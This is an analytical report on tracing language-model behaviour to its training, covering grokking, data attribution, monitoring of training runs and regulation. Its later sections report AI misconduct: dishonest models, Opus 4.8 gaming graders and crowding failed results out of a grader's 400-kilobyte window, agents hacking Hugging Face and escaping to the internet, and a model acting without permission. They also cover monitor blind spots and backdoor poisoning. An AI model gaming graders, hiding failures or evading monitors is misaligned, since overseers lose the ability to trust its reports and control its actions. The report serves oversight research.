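If models don't naturally describe their own behaviour accurately, perhaps they can learn to, but training changes the model. Suppose a developer records how a model behaves and trains it to give explanations that fit those records. The training may also change its behaviour, so the explanations it learns may describe how it behaved before training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this doesn't have to happen. They mainly used Qwen3-8B. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. The explanation counts as correct if it matches what the model actually does without the hint. This is a narrow definition of an explanation, but anyone can check such an explanation by running the model twice.

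They trained the model to minimise

explanation loss + λ × KL

The first term is low if the model reproduces explanations that fit its original behaviour. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the current ones. Fehlauer and colleagues used the same measure of disagreement. λ sets how strongly training penalises changes in the model's behaviour.

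The behaviour still changed somewhat. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. According to its training examples, removing the hint would change the answer, but that is no longer true. When the original and current behaviour required different explanations, as they do here, the trained model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time.

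Guo and colleagues got similar results on two other tasks. In one, the model judged who was at fault in a personal story, and the question was whether its verdict depended on whether the story was told in the first or third person. The figure for this task was 82%. In the other, the model explained whether its refusal of a request depended on the user's stated role, such as fiction writer. The figure for that task was 63%, not far above the 50% that would mean no preference for its current behaviour.

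When λ was zero, the effect reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. The researchers think this is because the behaviour then drifted too far from the training explanations. In the hint task, even a λ of about 0.005 produced the effect. Explanations from a different but similar model also worked. However, an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against the researchers' account, so similar behaviour may not be the only condition for the effect.

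Guo and colleagues also looked for signs that the model used some of the same internal computation to answer and to explain. They copied activations from one prompt into another, at many different places in the network, and measured how far each change shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. A change that affected the answer therefore tended to affect the explanation in the same direction, as one would expect if the explanation depends on how the model answers. They don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking or can report everything it computes.

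In these experiments, the researchers chose the hint, wording or role and then asked the model about it. A similar question about the horse photographs would have been whether removing the tag would change the classifier's answer. People who hadn't noticed the tag wouldn't have known to ask this, so even a model that always answered such questions correctly would have been little help to them.

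## Tracing behaviour back through training

Someone who finds an odd behaviour in a finished model can also use checkpoints saved during training to help find when it arose. Baherwani and colleagues had 154 checkpoints from each Pythia run. To find when a skill appeared, they tested a checkpoint in the middle, then one in the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. About eight tests are enough to narrow the change down to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. A developer can then check what data the model was training on during that interval, which settings changed, and what other behaviours appeared.

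This search works only if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it. That held for the skills Baherwani and colleagues tested, but it isn't always true. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that a Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost its ability to copy earlier text late in training. Testing only the finished model would not reveal this loss.

Output tests can also make a skill seem to appear later in training than it did. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a model can represent a distinction internally before its outputs express it, and this delay is largest early in training.

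Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the training text. Finding the interval in which a behaviour appears therefore narrows the search for its cause a lot. But the cause may lie earlier, because a behaviour can appear long after the training that produced it, and grokking is the best-known example of this.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables where the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. They trained one network on half of such a table for division. It got almost all of these examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of being able to fill in the other half until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to fill in that half almost perfectly.

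Someone who watched only the first 50,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and would never learn the rule. Power and colleagues call the late improvement grokking. They chose this run's settings to emphasise how late it can happen.

The delay grows as the amount of data shrinks. When networks trained on 25–30% of the entries in another table, each percentage point less data raised the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training examples and on new ones tended to rise together. So the surprising delay here comes from having too little data, and more data of the same kind removes it. Some tables, though, were too hard for the networks to learn the rule even from 95% of the entries.

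Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The finished network turns the two numbers a and b into angles on a circle and combines the angles. It then scores each possible answer c using terms of the form

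cos(w × (a + b − c))

A cosine is never larger than 1, and this one equals 1 when c is the correct sum. With a single value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as well. The network therefore adds cosines with five different values of w, which reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

Once the researchers knew this method, they could measure how far earlier versions of the network had developed it. They calculated a "restricted loss" by keeping only the five waves in the network's output, so this loss falls as the circle method improves. They also calculated an "excluded loss" on the training pairs by removing the five waves instead. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the circle method replaces them.

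| Epochs (passes through the training pairs) | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The training and test losses hardly changed for 8,000 epochs while the network was building the circle method. Its answers to new pairs improved only in the last phase, when weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised answers.

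This explanation came after the fact. Nanda and colleagues got the five values of w from the finished network, so they couldn't have calculated restricted loss while that network was still training. They also say their measures are specific to small networks on one task and don't predict when the jump will come.

### Early signs in language models

Grokking is less dramatic outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for images of digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly unusual set-up. Language models are also harder to study this way, because they are usually trained on each piece of text about once and nobody divides the text into training and test examples.

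*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) makes such a division using a grammar test. In each pair of sentences, the model should give a higher probability to the correct one, for example the one with "the dogs bark" instead of "the dogs barks". The paper separates pairs whose key phrase occurred word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase did not. On five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy earlier on phrases they had seen than on phrases they had not.

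The researchers compared this delay with those from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs, few of which produced one as long. But they had selected kinds of grammar where they could measure a delay, and they dropped a sixth that showed none. So delayed learning of this sort happens in ordinary pretraining, but the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for internal signs in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE. OLMoE contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only some of them. The researchers recorded each text's route. The routes of related texts continued to become more alike after the loss on those texts had levelled off. Two measures based on these routes closely tracked accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and question answering, with correlations between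 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value. Training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently.

These measures need no test questions, so they take few resources to compute, but they haven't yet provided advance warning. The researchers had only ten checkpoints, and they calculated the correlations using only those after accuracy had begun its lasting rise. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be highly correlated. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the accuracy figures come from versions of the model with extra fine-tuning, so pretraining may not fully explain them.

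Howe's preprint comes closer to a forecast. It uses an attention head that focuses on the previous token as a warning sign that a model will learn the kind of copying Baherwani and colleagues tested with their repetition task. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the previous-token pattern passed a fixed threshold before the model learned to copy, typically 975 steps before. Runs that passed the threshold earlier also learned to copy earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave a warning only 50 steps ahead.

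A useful warning sign must also be absent when the model won't learn the skill. Howe trained 15 models that couldn't learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none gave a false alarm. But in a second artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, all ten such models gave false alarms. The false alarms stopped when Howe required a slight improvement in copying as well as the attention pattern.

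The previous-token pattern also appeared before copying in public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, a family of open language models. Pythia models had the pattern after 1.07 billion tokens, when they could hardly copy. They could copy by the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Because the gap here is only one checkpoint, nobody can tell from these models how much warning a developer would have had.

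Early measures for language models therefore exist, but the best evidence for them comes from one simple skill that researchers already understood. Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities developers worry about have no known precursor. The developer of a very large model also has only one training run, so there are no failed runs in which to check the measures for false alarms.

### The same phases in different models

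Another approach is to study the whole course of training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (October 2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared three architectures, or network designs: a transformer, and Mamba and RWKV, which lack its attention mechanism. They trained each with the same six seeds on the same text and saved 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in total.

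They then took the probabilities that the models gave to tens of thousands of words and compared them with three simple statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. For example, after "once upon a", a model that used only word frequency would favour "the", while one that used short sequences would favour "time".

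All the models went through the same three phases. At first their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then frequency became less important and short sequences more important, and finally the balance settled. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases, differing only in timing, in existing transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some trained on a different body of text. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of their own 18 models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

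That can be true even though Pythia models with different seeds often disagreed on test questions and varied widely in when they learned skills, because word probabilities measure something different. Much of the agreement about words comes from facts that any language model learns, such as "the" being more common than "theorem". The answer to a test question can depend on a small difference between two plausible options, and a correlation of 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variation unshared.

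The three statistics also explain the least about large models late in training, whose behaviour people would most like to forecast. At their peak, early in training, the statistics account for 86–98% of the variation in a model's word probabilities. For the largest Pythia models, this share later falls much closer to half, by which time these models are starting to do better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Their advantage probably comes from the part of the variation that the statistics don't explain.

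There is also some evidence that models acquire skills in a regular way. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites studies in which language models acquired skills along broadly similar paths despite different seeds, model families and data mixtures. A developer can therefore expect the next model to go through familiar stages as it trains on more text, which counts against the idea that more data makes training as a whole less predictable. Predicting when a particular skill will appear is much riskier. The comparison between architectures is limited to small models with at most 169 million parameters, trained on about 2 billion tokens of text.

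### Estimating the influence of an example

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, but not which training examples caused it. Researchers use data attribution to identify those examples. They define an example's influence as the estimated change in an output if the example were removed from training or given more weight. The output can be any number calculated from the model, such as the probability of a particular answer.

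The obvious method is to train the model again without the example and compare. Doing this for every document in a large training set would take millions of training runs. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the finished model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes it in words as a dot product between the gradients of the training example and the test example, adjusted by the Hessian. In symbols, this is

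influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss on the training example changes as each parameter increases, and ∇f does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move. Where those slopes change quickly, a single example can't move the parameters far, because doing so would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

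An example's influence is the change in the output per unit of extra weight on that example. If there are n examples, each normally has a weight of 1/n, so removing one changes the output by about −influence/n.

Suppose the delivery program from the start of this report now has two training examples, a 2 km delivery that took 6 minutes and a 1 km delivery that took 8. The value of w with the lowest average squared error is 4, so the program estimates 40 minutes for 10 km. How much of that estimate is due to the slow 1 km delivery?

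Raising w by 1 adds 10 minutes to the estimate, so ∇f is 10. The loss on the slow delivery is (w − 8)², and its slope at w = 4 is −8. The slopes of the two losses change at rates of 8 and 2, and H is the average of these rates, 5. The influence is therefore −10 × (1/5) × (−8) = 16, and removing the delivery should change the estimate by −16/2 = −8 minutes, to 32. Training again without it gives w = 3 and an estimate of 30 minutes. The predicted change has the right direction but is slightly too small, because the formula treats H as fixed when removing half the data changes it. With thousands of similar deliveries, the error from removing one would be tiny.

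### Attribution for large models

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns. At two bytes per entry, storing it would take two million terabytes. Researchers who use influence functions on large models therefore have to approximate it.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) traces the development of data attribution methods. In 2017, Koh and Liang applied influence functions, a technique from classical statistics, to neural networks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by approximating the Hessian. Other researchers compare gradients at checkpoints saved during training. An example scores high if the parameter changes that lower its own loss would also lower the loss on the output being studied. A third approach is to train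 many models on random subsets of the data and see how the output varies.

More recent work has tried the calculation in reverse. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* starts with text the model wrote, trains one copy of the model slightly towards it and another slightly away from it, and ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Software libraries for attribution in large models, such as *dattri-LLM* (2026), save developers from writing the whole method from scratch.

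All of these methods need a behaviour to explain, so Ye and colleagues list attribution among the tools for use after training, separate from attempts to predict side effects beforehand.

### How reliable the estimates are

The best check on an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and see how its behaviour changes. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) points out that this takes too much computation for large language models, so researchers also use indirect tests. A common one checks whether a method ranks documents that state a fact above other documents when the model repeats that fact. But a document can state the fact without being the one the model learned it from.

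Influence estimates have often performed poorly when researchers tested them by changing the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples. It also describes an attack that uses influence functions to choose training examples, then alters them to change the model's behaviour. The attack worked reliably only on image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training. One would expect editing the chosen examples to work better if the scores had identified the ones that control a behaviour.

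The problem comes partly from approximating H and partly from the formula's assumption that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. That assumption holds for the delivery program. But developers often stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, and the loss of a large network is not a simple bowl.

Even a perfect calculation of each example's influence can mislead when an effect is spread over many examples. Souly and colleagues needed between 100 and 250 planted documents to create a backdoor. If a developer removed one of 250 and trained again, the backdoor would almost certainly still be there, so each document's calculated influence would be close to zero, although together they are the entire cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* likewise finds that redundant examples make attribution less accurate.

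Scores for single examples also miss the effects of combining examples. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, neither Michael's lists nor the clean lists alone made the model answer in German, but the two together did. Removing one clean list out of 100,000 would have made no difference, so its score would not have shown that the clean lists mattered.

*Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example may also score highly because it shares a different feature with the output, one that merely tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. Suppose a model gives reckless financial advice in a cheerful tone. The top-scoring documents might be the ones that taught it to be cheerful, and deleting them would make the model less cheerful but leave it just as reckless.

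Different attribution methods can give different results about which training data mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit this by choosing whichever method supports their claim. The risk is practical because *Under the Influence* lists paying the owners of training data among the possible uses of attribution.

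### Searching the training text

A simpler option is to search the training data for the words the model produced. OLMoTrace does this for models whose training data are fully open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, classes OLMoTrace as "verbatim" attribution, which looks for the longest matching stretches of text. The survey treats this separately from gradient-based methods.

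A match between a model's output and its training text is easier to check than an influence score, because anyone can open the document and see the words. If a model quotes a false statistic, finding the same sentence on a web page in its training data is a good lead. If a complete search doesn't find a long passage, that rules out word-for-word copying from that data. Michaelov and colleagues searched an index of the training text to make sure that none of their test sentences had appeared in it.

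But a match shows only that the text was available to the model. Even if the training data contain "17 × 24 = 408", a model might have given that answer had the line been left out. Common phrases can also match thousands of documents, and the matches don't show which of them influenced the output.

Text search can miss the cause of a behaviour when the cause looks nothing like the output. If a student model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers, a search based on its output would turn up pages about owls, not the lists. Similarly, a search for text about the telegraph would miss the old bird names that led a model to talk about it. Influence scores could in principle find such examples because they don't depend on shared words, but their results with language models have been weak, so a high score should be treated as a suggestion about what to test.

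Developers can often afford to run that test on fine-tuning data by removing the suspected examples, training again with several seeds, and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Testing pretraining data would mean repeating the most expensive stage of training, though an experiment on a smaller model may give some indication.

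## Oversight of training in practice

In 2026, Anthropic found that part of Claude Opus 4.7's training, in which the model practised business skills and dealing with hostile agents, had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left that part out when it trained the next version, Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.7 had misbehaved in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email, negotiating with them and setting prices. Opus 4.8 didn't misbehave in the same way, but it earned less. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. At a lower effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

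Opus 4.8 also did better on several tests of honesty and care. When Anthropic asked questions about deliberately misleading code, Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 25% of the time because it hadn't investigated properly, and Opus 4.8 never did. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, the company says Opus 4.8 is around four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned.

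The missing business training may not explain all of this, because Anthropic also trains its models specifically to be honest. It may not explain all of the losses either. In some tests, instructions hidden in outside content misled Opus 4.8 more easily than Opus 4.7. In one test where the model operates a computer, single attacks worked 7.14% of the time on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.46% on Opus 4.7. The removed training included resistance to hostile agents, so its absence could be part of the reason. But in a web-browsing test, attacks worked less often on Opus 4.8 (31.5% compared with 40.0%), perhaps because the attackers had developed them against Opus 4.7.

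Anthropic reports that it monitors and investigates how different training tasks affect alignment, but in its account of this finding it doesn't explain how it identified the cause or how large the effect was. The clearest evidence would come from training several copies of the model from the same checkpoint, half with the business tasks and half without, and comparing how often they lie. Anthropic may have done this, or it may have noticed only that dishonesty rose at about the time the business tasks began, which would be a good lead but much weaker evidence.

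### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to both models can compare their honesty by giving them the same prompts, but outsiders would need the business tasks, the rewards and the checkpoints to check why the two differ. Anthropic's public description of the training data doesn't help much, because it would fit many language models, including ones that weren't trained on business tasks. It lists public web content, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and mentions removing duplicates and filtering.

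The UK AI Security Institute tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 before release, which gave it more access than the public had. It found that the model never sabotaged safety research on its own initiative. When the institute started the model partway through an act of sabotage, the model continued 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. These results are useful, but they come from tests of outputs, so they don't show what the business practice had done to Opus 4.7.

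Even published figures can be impossible to check from outside. In a test where models summarised coding work that had partly failed, Mythos Preview left out important problems 27.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but it is more than sevenfold by these figures. Outside readers would need the underlying results to find out which number is wrong.

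### What developers watch while a model trains

Developers have published most about monitoring reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a task leaves a transcript of what the model wrote and did. In pretraining, the model only predicts text that already exists, so developers have no actions to review and must rely on the data, the loss and tests of checkpoints.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of its training. It used Opus 4.7 to summarise them and score each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. In about 0.1% of attempts, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. For example, it sometimes worked out a hidden scoring formula and optimised for that. It also recovered reference solutions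 left in a project's file history.

In another case, an early checkpoint had to add a post to a company's social media schedule. The task didn't explicitly mention a grader, but the model wrote a list of what a grader would probably check. Anthropic considers the growth of this habit the most concerning trend it saw during training. It also found internal signs that the model sometimes reasoned similarly without writing it down.

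The finished model nevertheless behaved better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's tests, so someone who saw only the test results would have had little reason to worry. Whether the habit matters is still uncertain. If a model learns to aim at the grader instead of the task, its test scores become worse evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading it, but Anthropic found no sign that this had happened.

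OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors a model continuously instead of reviewing samples. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

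The successive stages matter because even a good detector raises many false alarms when real breaches are rare. Suppose a training run has ten million attempts, 100 of which contain a serious breach. A detector catches 95 of these but also flags one harmless attempt in 1,000. People would then have to examine about 10,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, this would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work for one person. Automated investigators can remove most of the false alarms, but each extra stage could also dismiss some of the 95 real breaches.

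Developers also test checkpoints as training continues. Anthropic bases its judgements about dangerous capabilities on trends during training as well as on release candidates. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI tests how easily its monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

### What the pauses showed

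OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it isolated its research systems more strictly, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned run for longer because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave well and the safeguards would work. That is a reasonable precaution, though forecasts based on smaller models have often missed what larger ones learn.

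In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that lists previously unknown flaws in open-source software and wrongly configured services that let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out more difficult routes.

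METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

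Most of the published conditions for restarting concerned containing and monitoring models. Those are sensible priorities after an escape, but they don't address why the models learned to behave this way. A developer can also test safeguards without answering that question. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had improved its monitoring of a model that works on long tasks, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Because OpenAI chose the situations from known failures, the result is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle unfamiliar situations.

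OpenAI separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about its own actions and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. According to a newspaper report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to keep the base model and repeat only the reinforcement learning. This is a good plan if the fault came from reinforcement learning, but if it came from pretraining, the next version could have the same problem. Tests of the finished model alone can't determine which stage caused the fault.

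### Making the case before training continues

In some industries, a company has to make a safety case before anyone uses a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to start earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because new abilities can appear at each level of capability, which makes a safety case harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

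The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several proposed safeguards for the training process, including reviews of training datasets by AI agents and people, graders that penalise models for exploiting their test environments, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't reward models for leaving their cheating out of it. Monitors would still read the reasoning, but their findings would not be used directly as rewards.

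OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in storage that allows each file to be written only once. An incident during Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.8 shows why a complete record matters. A grading model was reading only the last 400 kilobytes of each transcript to decide whether the work was finished. Opus 4.8 concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its work, and decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough successful test results to push the earlier failures out of those 400 kilobytes. Write-once storage would have preserved the failures for an investigator, but it wouldn't have stopped this tactic, because the grader read only the end.

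A convincing safety case would also have to state what could go wrong if the run continues and how likely the safeguards are to prevent that. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of serious breaches. A reviewer should ask how the developer measured that rate. If the developer planted breaches to test the monitor, natural ones could be harder to detect. If it used real breaches, the count leaves out any that nobody noticed.

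thezvi doubts whether the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. The company still judges its own case, though. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The same framework already required safeguards during the development of models with critical capabilities, whether or not the company planned to release them.

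### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer designed the model to optimise, where the data came from, and how the developer selected them. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public can't. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, including the main data sources, using a European Commission template.

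These documents would help a regulator ask better questions, but they describe training instead of preserving it. A description of the data used for Opus 4.7 might mention simulated business tasks, but it wouldn't show that those tasks made the model less honest unless Anthropic had already found this out and written it down.

The act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, to record relevant events automatically while they operate. Providers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log could show which candidates a hiring system rejected, but not which training examples taught it to reject them. To investigate the training, an inspector would turn to the separate technical documentation that high-risk systems need, which covers the training data and methods. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems begin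 on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, any cleaning by the developer, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, so a reader can learn that a model was trained on text from other models, but not what instructions those models had received. The experiment with the owl-loving teacher model showed that these instructions can matter more than the text.

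OpenAI's own compliance plan also concentrates on models in use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the EU act and a separate California law on frontier AI, applies the company's risk processes to externally deployed models and, for risks from models circumventing oversight, to some used internally. Three US agencies have issued ten practices for handling incidents earlier, during training and evaluation, but these are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

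California has also started to set rules for those who would check such records. A new law, SB 813, provides for criteria to designate independent organisations that can evaluate AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire them. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent and keep their documentation. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains.

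### How bank supervisors approached the same problem

Banks have long relied on models whose errors can be expensive. In 2011 guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to evaluate whether a model's design was conceptually sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. This comparison uses the 2011 text, regardless of any later revisions.

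The pneumonia networks show why a supervisor might want to check both the method and the outcomes. A review of the data could have caught the problem with asthma, which checking outcomes alone would have missed. But outcomes still need checking, because even a sensible design can fail when customers or markets change.

It is harder to judge whether a large language model is conceptually sound. A bank can explain why income belongs in a formula for predicting loan defaults, but nobody can explain each parameter in a network with billions of them. The nearest equivalent is to ask developers why they chose particular data and rewards, what they expected the model to learn from them, and what evidence they have that it did. Anthropic's reasons for teaching Opus 4.7 business skills were presumably sensible, and the model did become better at business, but the training also had an unwanted side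 effect that those reasons didn't cover.

The 2011 guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to object and have enough influence to get it changed. It covered purchased models too, whose code banks might not be able to see. For these, banks would have to rely more on benchmarks and on changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed. Most organisations that use a commercial language model also can't see its code and have to rely more on these methods.

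### The records an overseer would need

An overseer who wants to know why a model behaves as it does needs more than a description of its training. Each record in this list would answer a question that came up in an experiment or incident:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The training data, or a searchable index of them, with dates of use | Did the model see this text, and when? |
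| The origin of synthetic data, including which model wrote them and under what instructions | Could the data pass on a trait that a reader wouldn't notice? |
| Every version of the rewards and graders, including whether graders saw the written reasoning | What behaviour did training strengthen, and could it have taught the model to hide something? |
| Seeds, settings and a dated log of changes | What changed before the behaviour appeared, and can someone repeat the run? |
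| Checkpoints from each stage and from just before and after major changes | When did the behaviour appear? |
| Complete transcripts from reinforcement learning, in storage that nobody can edit | What did the model do to earn its rewards? |
| Results of comparison runs, including failed and abandoned ones | Did the suspected data cause the behaviour, or could it have been chance? |
| Monitoring alerts, reviewers' decisions and tests of the monitor with planted failures | How much misbehaviour could the monitor have missed? |
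| Reasons for pauses and restarts, with the names of those who approved them | Did anyone act on what the monitoring found? |

For Opus 4.7, the most useful records would be the business tasks, their rewards, the checkpoints from before and after training on those tasks, and any comparison runs. With these, an outside expert could test Anthropic's explanation without reading the pretraining data. If Anthropic hadn't saved the checkpoints, the expert would first have to repeat part of the training.

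Data attribution scores aren't on the list because an overseer can calculate them later from the data and the checkpoints, and the scores are too unreliable to replace either.

### Cost, secrecy and volume

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, in which a model produces text and actions. That is a substantial amount for a company whose progress depends on computing power. The percentage increase in total training costs should be smaller, because training also uses computing to adjust the model's parameters.

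Storing checkpoints is much cheaper than doing comparison runs. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keeping 154 of them, the number Baherwani and colleagues had for each Pythia run, would take about 308 terabytes and cost about $6,000 a month at a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte per month. Checkpoints from which a developer can resume training are several times larger, but storing them still costs little compared with training the model. Because comparison runs are expensive, it makes sense to require them for later stages of training and to rely on smaller models for questions about pretraining.

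Trade secrets are a better reason not to publish everything. A competitor could learn a lot from a full list of Anthropic's training tasks. But an inspector can see records that the public can't, as the EU act already allows for technical documentation. Anthropic tried something similar when it gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether a draft of its safety findings was fair. The model's published review called the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. A human auditor could have the same access under a confidentiality agreement. The public would still have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters.

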